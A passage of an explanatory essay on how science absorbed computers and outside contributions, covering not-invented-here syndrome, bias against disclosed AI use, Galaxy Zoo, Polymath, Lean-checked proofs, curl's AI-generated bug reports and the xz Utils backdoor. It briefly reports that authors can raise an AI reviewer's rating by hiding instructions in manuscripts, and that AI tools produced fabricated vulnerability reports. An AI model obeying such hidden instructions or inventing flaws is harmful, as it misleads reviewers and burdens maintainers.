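Programming was a new job, and people came to it from many backgrounds. Klara von Neumann, John's wife, seems to have been mainly responsible for designing and coding the Los Alamos simulations in detail, although her formal education in mathematics had ended at school. Kendrew had to learn programming alongside crystallography. The Cambridge radio astronomer Martin Ryle never programmed, though his telescopes depended on computers.

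Papers rarely listed programmers as authors. *Scientific Computing in the Cavendish Laboratory and the pioneering women Computors* (Allan and Leedham, 2021) examined hundreds of papers from 1949 to 1975. In astronomy, women accounted for 57 percent of the references to programmers and operators but only 4 percent of the authors. In crystallography, the figures were 62 and 13 percent. Allan thinks sexism may explain part of this but not all of it, because David Wheeler, who devised an important algorithm for the radio astronomers, also received only an acknowledgment.

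The astronomers' papers usually gave too little detail about their programs for a reader to understand the algorithms, and none of the group's program booklets survive. Other scientists could compare the results with their own observations, but they would have had trouble checking how the computer had produced those results.

Few laboratories could afford their own computer, so most had to share or borrow one. In 1948, von Neumann asked the director of Los Alamos to send the Army a formal request for time on ENIAC. The University of Minnesota decided that demand was too low to justify buying a computer, so its crystallographers used a company's machine after office hours. Cambridge gave researchers in many fields access to one machine, EDSAC, which the university's *EDSAC Blue Plaque Event Commemorative Booklet* (2026) credits with a part in three Nobel Prizes.

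Sharing a computer required rules about who could run it. Cambridge's computing center had three grades of access to EDSAC 2. Ordinary users could run programs only during the day, when staff were present. Partially authorized users could work as late as they liked and switch the machine off afterward, and fully authorized users could also switch it on. The center also threatened to confiscate tapes that users had patched with Scotch tape, because the patches could come off and jam the tape reader.

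### Where computers took hold

In *What Difference Did Computers Make?* (2006), the historian Jon Agar argues that computers entered the sciences where organized calculation already existed. Laboratories that had already broken their calculations into routine steps could program those steps, while others had to create the routine first.

Crystallography is the best example of how laboratories changed. *The Roots of Bioinformatics* describes how crystallographers moved from homemade analog machines to punched cards in the late 1940s, and then to electronic computers. In the American Crystallographic Association's *For the love of computers in the 1950s*, a former doctoral student recalls spending the first year learning crystallography and how to use punched-card machines for the work. Kendrew had recorded the phases for the first myoglobin map in a notebook of 400 hand-drawn diagrams, which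 he gave to Dickerson as a guide to what the new program should do.

Los Alamos also had organized calculation, and von Neumann's plan would have suited human computers. But the simulations soon grew into work that no computing office had done before. Berkeley's physicists had a method for analyzing events by hand, yet Alvarez planned to use electronic computers before the large chamber existed. Agar's thesis therefore explains where computers arrived first better than it explains how much they changed laboratories.

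These three cases are also a weak test, because all of them are successes in sciences that relied on calculation. Biomedicine is a better test. *Biomedical Computing* (2012), by the historian Joseph November, describes how the US National Institutes of Health spent heavily from about 1960 to bring computers into biology and medicine, where researchers were slow to take them up. Many biologists had few routine calculations to hand over, as Agar's thesis would predict. But the machines were also badly suited to much of their work. A physiologist might want to follow an animal's nerve signals during an experiment, but most large computers processed data in batches at a computing center. Engineers at MIT designed a small laboratory computer, the LINC, partly to solve this problem.

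Life scientists who already had organized calculation could get a computer much earlier. Rothamsted, a British agricultural research station, had employed human computers since the 1920s and added punched-card equipment in the 1940s. *The Computerization of the Rothamsted Statistics Department* (Parolini, 2012) describes how the station acquired an electronic computer in 1954. Frank Yates, the department's head, wanted it mainly for statistical problems that were almost impossible to solve with the existing equipment. His contacts also helped, because one of the two scientists who reviewed the department's request was Patrick Blackett, whom he knew from doing operational research during the war.

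### Why the larger gains took time

Even laboratories with suitable routines didn't get the full benefit at once. Rothamsted's computer came with programs for input and output but none for statistics, so the staff had to write the statistical programs themselves. Cambridge's radio astronomers published their first paper using EDSAC in 1953 but used it only occasionally for several years. They came to depend on computers after adopting a technique that combined signals from several antennas and required too much calculation to do by hand. By 1965, more than 40 percent of the group's papers had needed a computer.

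The economic historian Paul David described a longer delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Factories had used a central steam engine to drive every machine through shafts and belts. Many owners at first replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts, which brought only modest savings. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and build lighter, single-story factories. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. They took roughly another twenty years to reach half.

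Similarly, physicists at Berkeley still had to make the same slow adjustments by hand when a computer only reconstructed tracks. The group gained far more once it had automated most of the steps between the photograph and the graph. This took only about a decade, perhaps because a new research group had less old equipment and fewer established habits to replace than a factory did.

Later research on companies supports David's general point. In *Computing Productivity* (2003), Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt studied 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. They found that computers contributed up to five times as much to productivity growth over periods of five to seven years as over one year. They think this is because firms also had to invest in new ways of working, which took time. The pattern fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, since well-managed firms may have bought more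 computers.

New ways of working can also bring new routine tasks. In an essay for the OECD, Flanagan, Ribeiro and Ferri discuss synthetic biology laboratories where robots have taken over jobs such as pipetting. Researchers now prepare and supervise the robots, and have much more data to check and standardize. This work often falls to junior researchers and does little to help them get promoted. Similarly, Rothamsted's human computers went from doing calculations to punching tape and handling printouts, and no longer needed to understand the analysis.

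Flanagan and colleagues also warn that scientists can lose skills when machines do their work. For example, statistical software lets researchers run tests they don't understand, which may have contributed to the misuse of those tests and to published results that other scientists can't reproduce. The evidence for these effects is still limited because few scholars have studied how automation changes scientists' daily work.

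## Why do organizations resist research done elsewhere?

Electronic computers mostly took over arithmetic that scientists were glad to give up, but researchers can be much less welcoming when outsiders solve problems they consider their own. The German engineering association VDMA posted six technical problems that its member companies could not solve. Nearly 20 proposals arrived for each problem, and many were feasible, Hannen, Antons and colleagues report in *Containing the Not-Invented-Here Syndrome in external knowledge absorption and open innovation*. The companies adopted none of the proposals. Their developers insisted on working out their own solutions, and the association eventually shelved the project.

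Organizations may resist outside research because of not-invented-here syndrome, a bias against knowledge from elsewhere. The bias often comes from a threat to professional identity, since people who take pride in solving problems may feel that an outside answer makes them less valuable. People also reject outside work because they don't understand it or have good reason to doubt its quality, and any of these reasons can look like stubbornness to an outsider.

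Cohen and Levinthal suggest that an apparent case of not-invented-here syndrome may really be lockout, and so a failing only in hindsight. The engineers who dismiss a good idea may lack the background to judge it because their firm stopped investing in the field years earlier, when that seemed sensible. In that case, telling them to be more open-minded would do little good, since they would need training or colleagues who already know the field.

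### Teams that stay together too long

Engineers had long suspected that a team whose members stay together for years comes to believe it has a monopoly on knowledge in its field. Katz and Allen (1980), in *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome*, tested this at the research facility of a large American corporation, with 345 professionals in 50 project teams. On one randomly chosen day a week for 15 weeks, each person listed everyone they had talked to about work. Nine managers rated the projects they knew on a seven-point scale. Each row of this table covers ten teams:

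| Members' average time on the project | Average performance rating |
|---|---|
| Under 1.5 years | 4.29 |
| 1.5 to 2.4 years | 4.89 |
| 2.5 to 3.4 years | 4.87 |
| 3.5 to 4.9 years | 4.82 |
| 5 years or more | 4.07 |

Katz and Allen also fitted a curve to moving averages of the ratings, where *t* is the average number of years on the project:

**performance = 4.89 × *t*^0.27 × *e*^(−0.10*t*)**

The power term rises as people learn to work together, and the exponential term falls as something makes the team less effective. The curve peaks at 0.27/0.10, or 2.7 years. The curve fits very well, partly because the averaging had already removed much of the scatter.

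Among teams whose members had worked together for an average of at least two and a half years, those together longer talked less with professionals outside the company. They also talked less among themselves, which Katz and Allen had not expected. The members' age did not explain these teams' lower performance ratings. The published version of the study, *Investigating the Not Invented Here (NIH) syndrome* (1982), attributes the lower ratings mainly to reduced communication.

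The details fit the theory less well. In the 12 development projects, the decline seemed to go with less contact with other divisions of the company, such as marketing and manufacturing, rather than with outside professionals. Katz and Allen attribute this to development teams getting outside technology through gatekeepers. None of the five longest-standing development teams had one.

The study compared different teams at one time and didn't follow any team as it aged. Perhaps the best engineers had left the older projects, or the older projects were harder. The ratings were managers' opinions. Nobody observed a team rejecting an outside idea, so these teams may have missed good ideas because they never heard about them.

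David Antons and Frank Piller reviewed the research in 2015 and found that very few studies had measured not-invented-here syndrome directly, according to HYPE Innovation's *The not invented here syndrome*. Most of those that had used questionnaires about topics such as working with outsiders or trusting their technology, but people don't always know or admit their biases. In *Assessing the not-invented-here syndrome* (2017), Antons, Declerck and colleagues therefore developed a new survey and an implicit-association test, which infers attitudes from how quickly people sort words into categories. They used four studies with 1,238 people. Even an accurate measure of someone's attitude can't show whether the ideas they rejected were good.

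### NASA's open challenges

An experiment at NASA comes closer to showing that, because staff there tested some of the outside solutions. For *Dismantling Knowledge Boundaries at NASA*, Lifshitz-Assaf (2018) spent three years studying a Houston directorate that works on keeping astronauts healthy, and conducted 104 interviews. In 2009 the directorate began posting 14 of its most important research problems on three websites where anyone could propose a solution. The problems included packaging that keeps food fresh, a laundry system for near-weightlessness and a way to distinguish Martian life from life on Earth. Prizes ranged from $15,000 to $30,000. NASA's staff and contractors kept working on the same problems.

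After three months, more than 3,000 people from 80 countries were working on the 14 problems. They submitted over 300 solutions, and NASA's staff judged three problems solved, six partly solved and five unsolved. NASA's usual process produced no major advance on any of the problems in the same period. But NASA's projects normally took three to five years, so a comparison over such a short time favors the websites.

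The most impressive answer concerned solar storms, which can endanger astronauts and disable satellites. The best existing algorithms could predict a flare one or two hours ahead with 50 percent accuracy. NASA posted the problem in December 2009, asking for a forecast 4 to 24 hours ahead, and had 11 solutions within three months. The winner was a semiretired radio engineer from rural New Hampshire who used radio equipment on the ground instead of the usual satellite data. The engineer's algorithm could forecast flares eight hours ahead with 75 percent accuracy, and NASA's own specialists got 80 to 85 percent when they tested it. (These percentages don't separate false alarms from missed flares, so they are only a rough guide to how useful the forecasts were.)

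Managers wanted to make open challenges routine, but staff resisted at a workshop to plan the next round. One scientist called the idea "quite a slap in the face". Others were uncomfortable naming problems they couldn't solve. In private meetings afterward, staff mostly raised legal, technical and purchasing concerns. Managers dealt with these quickly, but the resistance continued.

Over the next two years, the staff went in very different directions:

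| Response | Share of staff | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Opened nearly everything | 13% | Shared their data and problems, and used outside solutions |
| Opened parts of their work | 30% | Looked outside at important stages, and tested and used what they found |
| Pretended to take part | 22% | Posted minor problems and ignored the answers |
| Refused openly | 11% | Avoided the program and left its solutions untested |
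| Had little to do with it | 24% | Carried on as before |

People in the second group had a flexible graphite material for food packaging shipped from Europe and tested it in NASA's food laboratory. The pretenders were harder to spot. One lead scientist couldn't find a solution the lab had received or remember where it was. In another lab, the leaders hadn't told their staff that they were taking part.

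Lifshitz-Assaf attributes this resistance to professional identity. These scientists and engineers thought of themselves as problem solvers. They had always worked with contractors, but they chose the contractors and still felt that the work was theirs. With the open challenges, they only posed the problem, and strangers did the part they had trained for and enjoyed. Doubts about quality don't explain the resistance well, because the people who rejected the solutions hadn't tested them. A lack of background doesn't either, since supporters and opponents often worked in the same lab and had similar training.

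The people who used outside answers came to see their job differently. In one tense meeting, a respected lead scientist told colleagues that they were "solution seekers", whose responsibility was to find an answer wherever it came from. Many adopted the name. A solution seeker needs to describe a problem in terms that people in other fields understand, search widely, test what turns up and fit the pieces together. In 2012, a medical engineer urgently needed a device to monitor astronauts' health on the space station. The engineer spent a weekend searching online and found a physician who had built one in a garage. The device worked, and colleagues retold the story with the engineer as its hero.

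It is less clear that the new identity caused the new behavior, because using outside solutions may also have changed how people saw themselves. Lifshitz-Assaf thinks the two reinforced each other. Age, education, rank and even success with the first challenges didn't predict who would change, but people who had moved between projects, units and disciplines were more likely to change. This is consistent with Katz and Allen's finding that teams did best with some gradual turnover.

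### Identical work with an AI label

Researchers can separate bias from doubts about quality by showing people identical work and changing only what they are told about its source. In settings other than research, people often respond less favorably when told that AI was used. For example, *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann in which disclosing AI use consistently reduced trust in people and organizations.

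*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of German theses in which evaluators preferred texts labeled as human-written, even when the labels were wrong. In the paper's own randomized trial, researchers edited abstracts that either people or AI had written, and other researchers, who didn't know the original source, decided which to accept. The source made no difference to their decisions, but because they didn't know it, the trial compares the quality of the abstracts and can't reveal a bias against AI.

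*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls et al., 2026) describes a study in which machine learning experts judged abstracts written by people, written by AI or edited by AI. Experts who knew how each abstract was produced rated all three kinds higher than experts who had to guess, and most often chose the AI-edited version.

In their own experiment, Leysen and colleagues tested whether disclosing AI use changes the ratings that AI reviewers give a paper. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, now requires authors to state how they used AI. They took 150 real submissions, changed only this statement and collected 23,652 reviews from six AI models. Saying that AI had helped with writing, code or research made no significant difference to any model's ratings. Saying that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments significantly lowered three models' ratings. Saying that AI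 had done everything lowered the average rating from all six.

They also simulated a conference at which a single AI reviewer picks the best 27.4 percent of papers. The reviewer sometimes rejects an accepted paper on a second review, even if nothing has changed. When the papers disclosed the use of an AI agent, the models with a significant penalty for disclosure rejected 8 to 18 percentage points more of the accepted papers than when the papers were unchanged.

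Some of these penalties may be reasonable. The statement that AI did everything didn't mention human review, so a reviewer could mark the paper down because nobody seemed to have checked it. The penalty for the agent statement is better evidence of bias, because that statement said the authors had reviewed each step and took responsibility. Still, Leysen and colleagues tested only one basic wording for each level of AI use, and they know of no study that tests whether such a statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating.

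A penalty for disclosing AI use also encourages authors not to disclose it. Leysen and colleagues cite an estimate that in early 2025, about 40 journal papers showed statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. Readers then lose information that could help them decide how carefully to check a paper.

### Too much doubt and too little

An organization can rationally treat the same result differently depending on its source. Suppose 80 percent of a familiar group's results are right but only 40 percent of a new source's, and a quick check passes every correct result and a fifth of the wrong ones. A result that passes is then 95 percent likely to be right if it came from the familiar group but only 77 percent likely if it came from the new source, so it makes sense to examine the new source's results further. If a more thorough check still passes every correct result but only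 1 percent of wrong ones, a result from the new source that passes is over 98 percent likely to be right, and its origin hardly matters.

Such doubts can also become outdated. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in Nature-family journals. All three AI reviewers scored higher than the lowest-rated human reviewer on correctness, significance and evidence, and they raised some issues that no human had. But the AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped with one another much more than the humans' did, so their errors may be correlated too.

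People also make the opposite mistake of relying too much on automated output. This tendency, called automation bias, leads them to accept wrong answers or overlook problems that the machine missed. Leysen and colleagues cite evidence that authors can raise an AI reviewer's rating by hiding instructions in a manuscript. A committee that trusted the rating would let those authors influence its decision. The same committee could make both mistakes by also marking down papers that disclose AI use.

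### Remedies

Hannen and colleagues interviewed 32 people in research and development and found 13 remedies for not-invented-here syndrome in use, including staff rotation, incentives and outside experts. All 32 used meetings to bring the two sides together, although many considered these fairly superficial. Fewer than a handful of published studies had tested any remedy. Those studies support training staff, creating a more open climate and introducing newcomers to the organization without teaching them to look down on outsiders.

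Hannen and colleagues tested another remedy, perspective taking, which means trying to see the project as the outside partner does. They surveyed people about 565 projects with an outside partner. People with a more negative attitude toward the partner's knowledge used less of it, and their projects were less successful. The link between a negative attitude and lower use was about 40 percent weaker among people who often took the partner's perspective than among those who seldom did.

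This is only a correlation, based on people's ratings of their own attitudes, behavior and success. The survey also counted adopting more of the partner's knowledge as better, without measuring whether that knowledge was correct. Training people to adopt more outside work could therefore make automation bias worse. The NASA engineers who put outside solutions through the same quality tests as their own had a better safeguard, because a fair test can keep people from both rejecting good outside work and accepting bad outside work.

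Testing takes time, however. One NASA scientist who opposed the open challenges compared finding a good answer to looking for a needle in a haystack. The scientist had only six or seven solutions to evaluate, but the objection would have been reasonable if there had been several thousand.

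## What happens when contributors far outnumber the people who check their work?

Some teams receive more outside work than they can evaluate. In May 2026, the small team that maintains curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, received 18 reports of possible security flaws in 24 hours. Two years earlier, that many would have taken two months to arrive, according to lead developer Daniel Stenberg's newsletter of May 18, 2026.

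Some research projects have absorbed work from huge numbers of strangers with little trouble because their organizers planned for it from the start. Open-source software projects also accept work from strangers, but most rely on a few maintainers to judge every contribution, and AI has made contributions much easier to produce.

### Galaxy Zoo

Astronomers sort galaxies by shape to study how they formed. The two main types are spirals, which have arms, and ellipticals, which look smooth. The Sloan Digital Sky Survey had photographed nearly a million galaxies, far too many for a few experts to look at. Software could sort them by features such as color, but color is only an indirect guide to shape. In 2007 a group of astronomers launched Galaxy Zoo, a website where anyone could look at a picture of a galaxy and click a button to classify it.

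The project's first paper, *Galaxy Zoo* (2008), reports more than 40 million classifications by about 100,000 people, or roughly 400 each. One astronomer working full-time at ten seconds per classification would have needed more than 50 years to make that many.

Nobody checked the individual answers. A later paper from the project, *Galaxy Zoo* (2011), reports that each galaxy received at least 20 classifications, and 38 on average, which the astronomers treated as votes. If each volunteer is right 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, one volunteer will misjudge about 200 galaxies in 1,000, but a majority vote of 21 volunteers will misjudge about one.

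The astronomers also tried giving less weight to people who often disagreed with the majority. Suppose seven people vote that a galaxy is spiral and three vote that it is elliptical, so spiral has 70 percent of the vote. If two of the three have a poor record and their votes count for a quarter each, spiral's share rises to 82 percent. Weighting changed few results. In *Galaxy Zoo* (2016), a catalog of galaxies photographed by the Hubble Space Telescope, the most consistent 95 percent of volunteers kept their full weight, and reducing the weight of the rest had very little effect.

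This kind of weighting penalizes volunteers who are right when the majority is wrong. For another catalog, also titled *Galaxy Zoo* (2016), the astronomers first weighted volunteers by how well they recognized bright stars that the team had already identified, so that a volunteer's weight could depend partly on known answers instead of on other volunteers' opinions.

More votes don't help with correlated errors like those Gertrude Blanch found in the New York computing office. A distant spiral galaxy can look so blurred that nearly everyone mistakes it for an elliptical. *Galaxy Zoo 1* (Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues, 2010) used the large number of votes to measure such biases. The public catalog described in *The Eighth Data Release of the Sloan Digital Sky Survey* (2011) labeled a galaxy spiral or elliptical only if that category had more than 80 percent of the vote after a correction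 for bias. It also listed the votes, so astronomers could see which galaxies the volunteers disagreed on.

Volunteers could also answer harder questions. *Galaxy Zoo 2* (Willett, Lintott and Bamford, 2013) describes a second round in which they classified details such as the curvature of a spiral galaxy's arms. At least 90 percent of the classifications agreed with those of professional astronomers. This is good evidence that volunteers can replace experts at this task, though experts looking at the same blurred picture might make some of the same mistakes.

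### Polymath1

In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited anyone interested to help find a new proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem in the comments of his blog. The theorem is about tic-tac-toe in many dimensions. Roughly, it says that if you fill any fixed fraction of the squares, however small, you can't avoid completing a line once the board has enough dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved it, but only with difficult methods from another field. Gowers wanted a more elementary proof, and to find out whether a large group could do mathematics together.

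The project, called Polymath1, was organized very differently from Galaxy Zoo. According to *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013), its guidelines favored a rapid exchange of informal ideas over dividing the problem into parallel tasks. *Toward a Comparative Cognitive History* (2012) adds that the rules discouraged participants from working alone for long without reporting back. Everyone therefore had to keep up with what everyone else was writing.

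Many comments arrived within 24 hours, and the group found a proof. Gowers and the physicist Michael Nielsen later counted 27 people who had made about 800 mathematical comments over 37 days. The resulting paper, *A new proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem* (2009), describes the work as that of "several researchers", although anyone could have joined. The group stayed small because few people could say anything useful about such a difficult problem.

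That was probably fortunate, because a participant had to read about 22 comments a day to keep up. If a hundred times as many people had commented at the same rate, each participant would have had to read more than 2,000 a day. Turning the discussion into papers took closer to six months than six weeks, according to *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014), a retrospective on a later project of the same kind.

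### The Equational Theories Project

In September 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao started a project that was much too large for people to check. It concerned the laws that operations such as addition and multiplication can obey. For example, addition is commutative, so 2 + 3 = 3 + 2, and associative, so (1 + 3) + 5 = 1 + (3 + 5).

The project's goal was to determine which laws imply which others. For example, a commutative operation doesn't have to be associative, and one counterexample is enough to show this. Averaging two numbers is commutative, but averaging 1 with 3 and the result with 5 gives 3.5, while averaging 3 with 5 and the result with 1 gives 2.5.

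There are 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times, and each might imply any of the other 4,693. That makes 22,028,942 questions. Someone who checked one answer a minute, day and night, would need about 42 years.

Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Equational Theories Project* that Polymath projects needed human moderators to review and combine contributions, which would not have worked at the scale of the Equational Theories Project. Its contributors instead had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. More than 50 people with varied backgrounds took part, and many of them had never met. They also used programs that search for proofs automatically. Lean checked every proof the same way, whether it came from a professor, a stranger or a program, so nobody had to decide whom to trust.

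The organizers posted tasks on a public board, and anyone could claim one by leaving a comment. Software limited each task to one person at a time, which reduced duplicated work. When a contributor submitted a proof, other software ran Lean on it, and a maintainer reviewed it before adding it to the project. In an earlier project, Tao had spent a lot of time tracking tasks by hand.

Contributors didn't need a separate proof for each of the 22 million answers. If an operation obeys 100 of the laws and breaks the other 4,594, then none of the 100 implies any of the 4,594, which settles 459,400 questions at once. Computers found 524 small examples that settled about 96 percent of the cases in which one law doesn't imply another. True implications can also be combined, since if law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. Only 10,657 of the roughly 8.2 million true implications needed a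 direct proof.

The project answered all the questions by April 14, 2025. Perhaps two dozen needed a specially invented argument, and the hardest took several months and more than 4,000 lines of Lean. The crowd and its programs settled the easy cases quickly, so the experts could work on the hard ones.

### What Lean checks

Lean translates each proof into a very simple language. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the accepted axioms and from results it has already checked. Kernel bugs are rare but do occur, so the Equational Theories Project also ran separate checking programs and banned some shortcuts that require trusting more of Lean's software.

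But Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove the famous conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines "prime" as "odd". Lean will accept an easy proof, because every even number above 2 is the sum of two odd numbers. The proof is correct, but it doesn't prove the conjecture. Bolan and colleagues write that human review is the only protection against this kind of mistake.

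Such review was relatively easy here because the 22 million questions had the same form. Once the maintainers had checked the project's definitions of an operation, a law and an implication, they could rely on them for every question. Unrelated theorems, such as those in the AI-written proofs that mathematicians now receive, can each require someone to check new definitions.

Lean also didn't check the programs that worked out most of the 22 million answers from the proofs it had checked, or the programs that listed the open questions. A simple numbering mistake in one of the listing programs could have led contributors to work on questions that made no sense.

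The maintainers therefore still had to review code and definitions, repair the automation, welcome newcomers and help people who were stuck. Bolan and colleagues compare this job to running a large laboratory experiment, and regret not having more maintainers at the start. With so few reviewers, some poor design choices got through and became hard to undo. Contributors wrote their own version of one basic mathematical theory before anyone realized that Lean's standard library already had it.

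### False alarms at curl

Stenberg started curl almost thirty years ago and estimates that it now has about thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), he explains that besides verifying a security report, the maintainers judge how serious the problem is, write a fix, find out when the mistake entered the code, and write a public advisory. They also have to discuss all of this with the person who reported the problem.

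For years, curl paid rewards for reports of real vulnerabilities. Language models then made it easy to produce a report that looked convincing but described a flaw that didn't exist, which maintainers called AI slop. The maintainers' records show how the reports changed:

| Period | Reports received | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 86 | Almost 13% |
| January to late November 2025 | 140 | Below 6% |
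| March and April 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| First week of August 2026 | 7 | 1 report |
| One delivery in November 2026 | 45 | 11% |

The first two rows come from Stenberg's newsletter of November 28, 2025. They mean that the team confirmed about 11 vulnerabilities in 2024 but no more than 8 in the first eleven months of 2025, despite receiving many more reports. The team identified 28 of the 2025 reports as slop, up from 6 the year before. That count was cautious, because Stenberg suspected AI was also behind many of the other mistaken reports.

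The maintainers tried several ways to discourage them. LWN, a news site that covers open-source software, reports that curl began asking people to declare whether they had used AI. Three or four people admitted it, and then nobody did. Banning people didn't work well because they could open a new account the next day, but criticizing them publicly helped a little.

At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said rewards gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg reports that submissions then fell substantially. But curl had also moved its reporting system from one website, HackerOne, to another, GitHub. Some people may not have found the new site, so we can't tell how much of the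 fall was due to ending the rewards.

### Too many good reports

Curl returned to HackerOne in March 2026, still offering no rewards, and the reports were suddenly much better. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop had stopped being a problem. Almost every report now involved AI, but most were very good, and a larger share than before identified at least an ordinary bug. In etn.se's *New problem*, Stenberg mainly credits better AI tools, since HackerOne had changed almost nothing and many other projects had seen the same improvement. Developers from Firefox, Python, the Linux kernel and more than 20 other projects confirmed the trend in an informal poll.

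In 2025 the team had to read at least 17 reports to find one real vulnerability, and by the spring of 2026 it had to read only six or seven. This didn't reduce its work, because a real vulnerability takes longer to handle than a false report. Suppose a maintainer needs 3 hours to judge a report and another 10 to handle a confirmed vulnerability. A hundred reports take 350 hours if five are real, but 450 hours if fifteen are. The number of reports also rose, and by late May more than one was arriving each day, four to five times the rate in 2024.

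Stenberg already worked about 50 hours a week on curl and was spending nearly every day on security reports. He also worried about his colleagues' health. The team could have ignored the reports but felt responsible for software that so many people use. Companies that use curl could have paid for more developers, but Stenberg didn't expect many to.

So the curl team announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that it would accept no vulnerability reports in July, except from customers with paid support contracts. At least three other projects followed its example. The maintainers spent the month resting, reviewing changes they had neglected and working on new code. No company bought a support contract to get around the pause.

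The team feared that a month's worth of reports would arrive in August, but Stenberg's August 2026 newsletters record only seven in the first week, and the rate stayed low the week after. Some of the people who would have reported problems in July seem not to have come back. The pause clearly helped the maintainers, but it is harder to say whether it harmed curl's users, because nobody knows what those people had found.

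The relief was temporary, and by early September the team again had a long queue, most of it from a single AI security company, according to Stenberg's newsletter of September 5, 2026. Ten days later, a researcher at Anthropic used the company's AI scanning service to find one of curl's worst flaws in years. In rare conditions, it could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. The maintainers confirmed the flaw within hours and moved their next release up by two weeks to deliver the fix. If the researcher had found it in early July, the report might have waited a month.

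The same service, OSS Scanner, sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email in November. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reports that five were real vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong. Following the advice in that last report would have created the flaw it described. Most of the 45 reports were useful, but many described problems that no user had ever run into. When Stenberg wrote about them in mid-November, 11 of the bugs were still unfixed.

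### Who pays for a bad contribution?

Curl's maintainers have worked on it for decades and are very good at their job. They had more trouble than Galaxy Zoo's astronomers mainly because each contribution took much longer to check.

| Project | Typical contribution | Who or what checks it | Cost of a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Zoo | One click | Other volunteers' votes | One bad vote among about 38 |
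| Polymath1 | A short comment | The other participants | A few minutes of each reader's time |
| Equational Theories Project | A proof | Lean, then a maintainer | Mostly the contributor's time, unless the definitions are wrong |
| Curl | A report that can run to hundreds of lines | A few maintainers | Hours of the maintainers' time |

Contributors to the Equational Theories Project had to fix any proof that failed in Lean before it could be added. At curl, a person could produce a false report in minutes that took the maintainers hours to disprove. When reports take this much longer to check than to produce, a team probably can't keep up for long by working harder.

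Stenberg wants reporters to do more of the work. A good report begins with a few sentences in the reporter's own words, because someone who can't explain a flaw briefly probably doesn't understand it. It should also include a reproducer, a small program that triggers the problem when the maintainers run it. AI has made reproducers much easier to write, and many reports now come with one.

A reproducer does some of what Lean does for a proof, because it quickly shows maintainers whether the software behaves as the report claims. But they still have to decide whether that behavior is dangerous or just odd. Of the 45 problems in the November email, 36 were real bugs that the service had wrongly called vulnerabilities. This mistake resembles a correct Lean proof of the wrong statement, and the maintainers needed several days to sort it out.

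### Limits on who can contribute

Security reports are only part of a maintainer's work. On GitHub, anyone can propose a change to a project's code by opening a pull request, which a maintainer reviews and accepts or rejects. Mitchell (2026), in *GitHub adds moderation tools for open source maintainers*, reports that the number of accepted pull requests nearly doubled in a year. A person or program had to approve each of these and also handle the rejected ones.

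Several projects have adopted explicit rules about AI-written contributions, which GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) calls a rational response to an imbalance. GitHub has also added settings that let a project turn off pull requests entirely or accept them only from people it has already approved (*New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026).

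A milder option is to limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once. If 200 outsiders each have ten open, a limit of two would cut the total from 2,000 to 400. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* argues that the limit also makes contributors decide which of their changes most deserve a review. That is plausible, and the post includes a comment that the limit "helped us want to review pull requests", but the post is GitHub's account of its own product. A comparison of how many good contributions similar projects received with and without a limit would be better evidence. People could also get around a limit by opening several accounts, as some did when curl banned them.

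Some projects ask an established contributor to vouch for newcomers before they can submit anything. Stenberg has suggested that curl may eventually need a reputation system. Restricting newcomers could hurt curl, because most of its vulnerability reports come from people who have never submitted anything to the project. Open-source projects also depend on newcomers for future maintainers.

Curl has tried to share the work more widely instead. Since October 26, 2026, it has asked people to report less serious vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help judge them, propose fixes or review advisories. Attackers can also read these reports, which gives them longer to exploit a flaw before the fix is released. Stenberg accepts this risk for minor flaws because the maintainers are close to their limit. Each report still takes as much work as before, and it is too early to tell whether enough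 volunteers will help.

### xz Utils

Overworked maintainers can also make the opposite mistake and trust a contributor too much. In March 2024, a software engineer investigating why logins on a test system had become slightly slow discovered a backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to get into computers. It was in xz Utils, a set of tools for compressing files that most versions of Linux include.

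One unpaid maintainer had looked after xz Utils for years and had little time for it. A contributor whom nobody in the project had met sent useful fixes for more than two years. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same person, complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed the maintainer to share control. The maintainer eventually let the contributor publish new versions, and the contributor used this access to add a backdoor, part of which was disguised as test data. An engineer found it before it had reached most users.

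Limits on pull requests would not have stopped this attacker, who was patient and sent good work. A vouching system might even have helped the attacker, since the maintainer would have vouched for such a reliable contributor. Reviewers save time by checking trusted people's work less carefully, but this also gives attackers a reason to earn trust.

The Equational Theories Project ran Lean on every proof, no matter how long its author had been contributing. Nobody has an equally reliable test for whether software secretly does something harmful. Someone had to read the code closely, but the maintainer had accepted help because they didn't have time to do everything alone.

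## How did structural biology take in AlphaFold's predictions?

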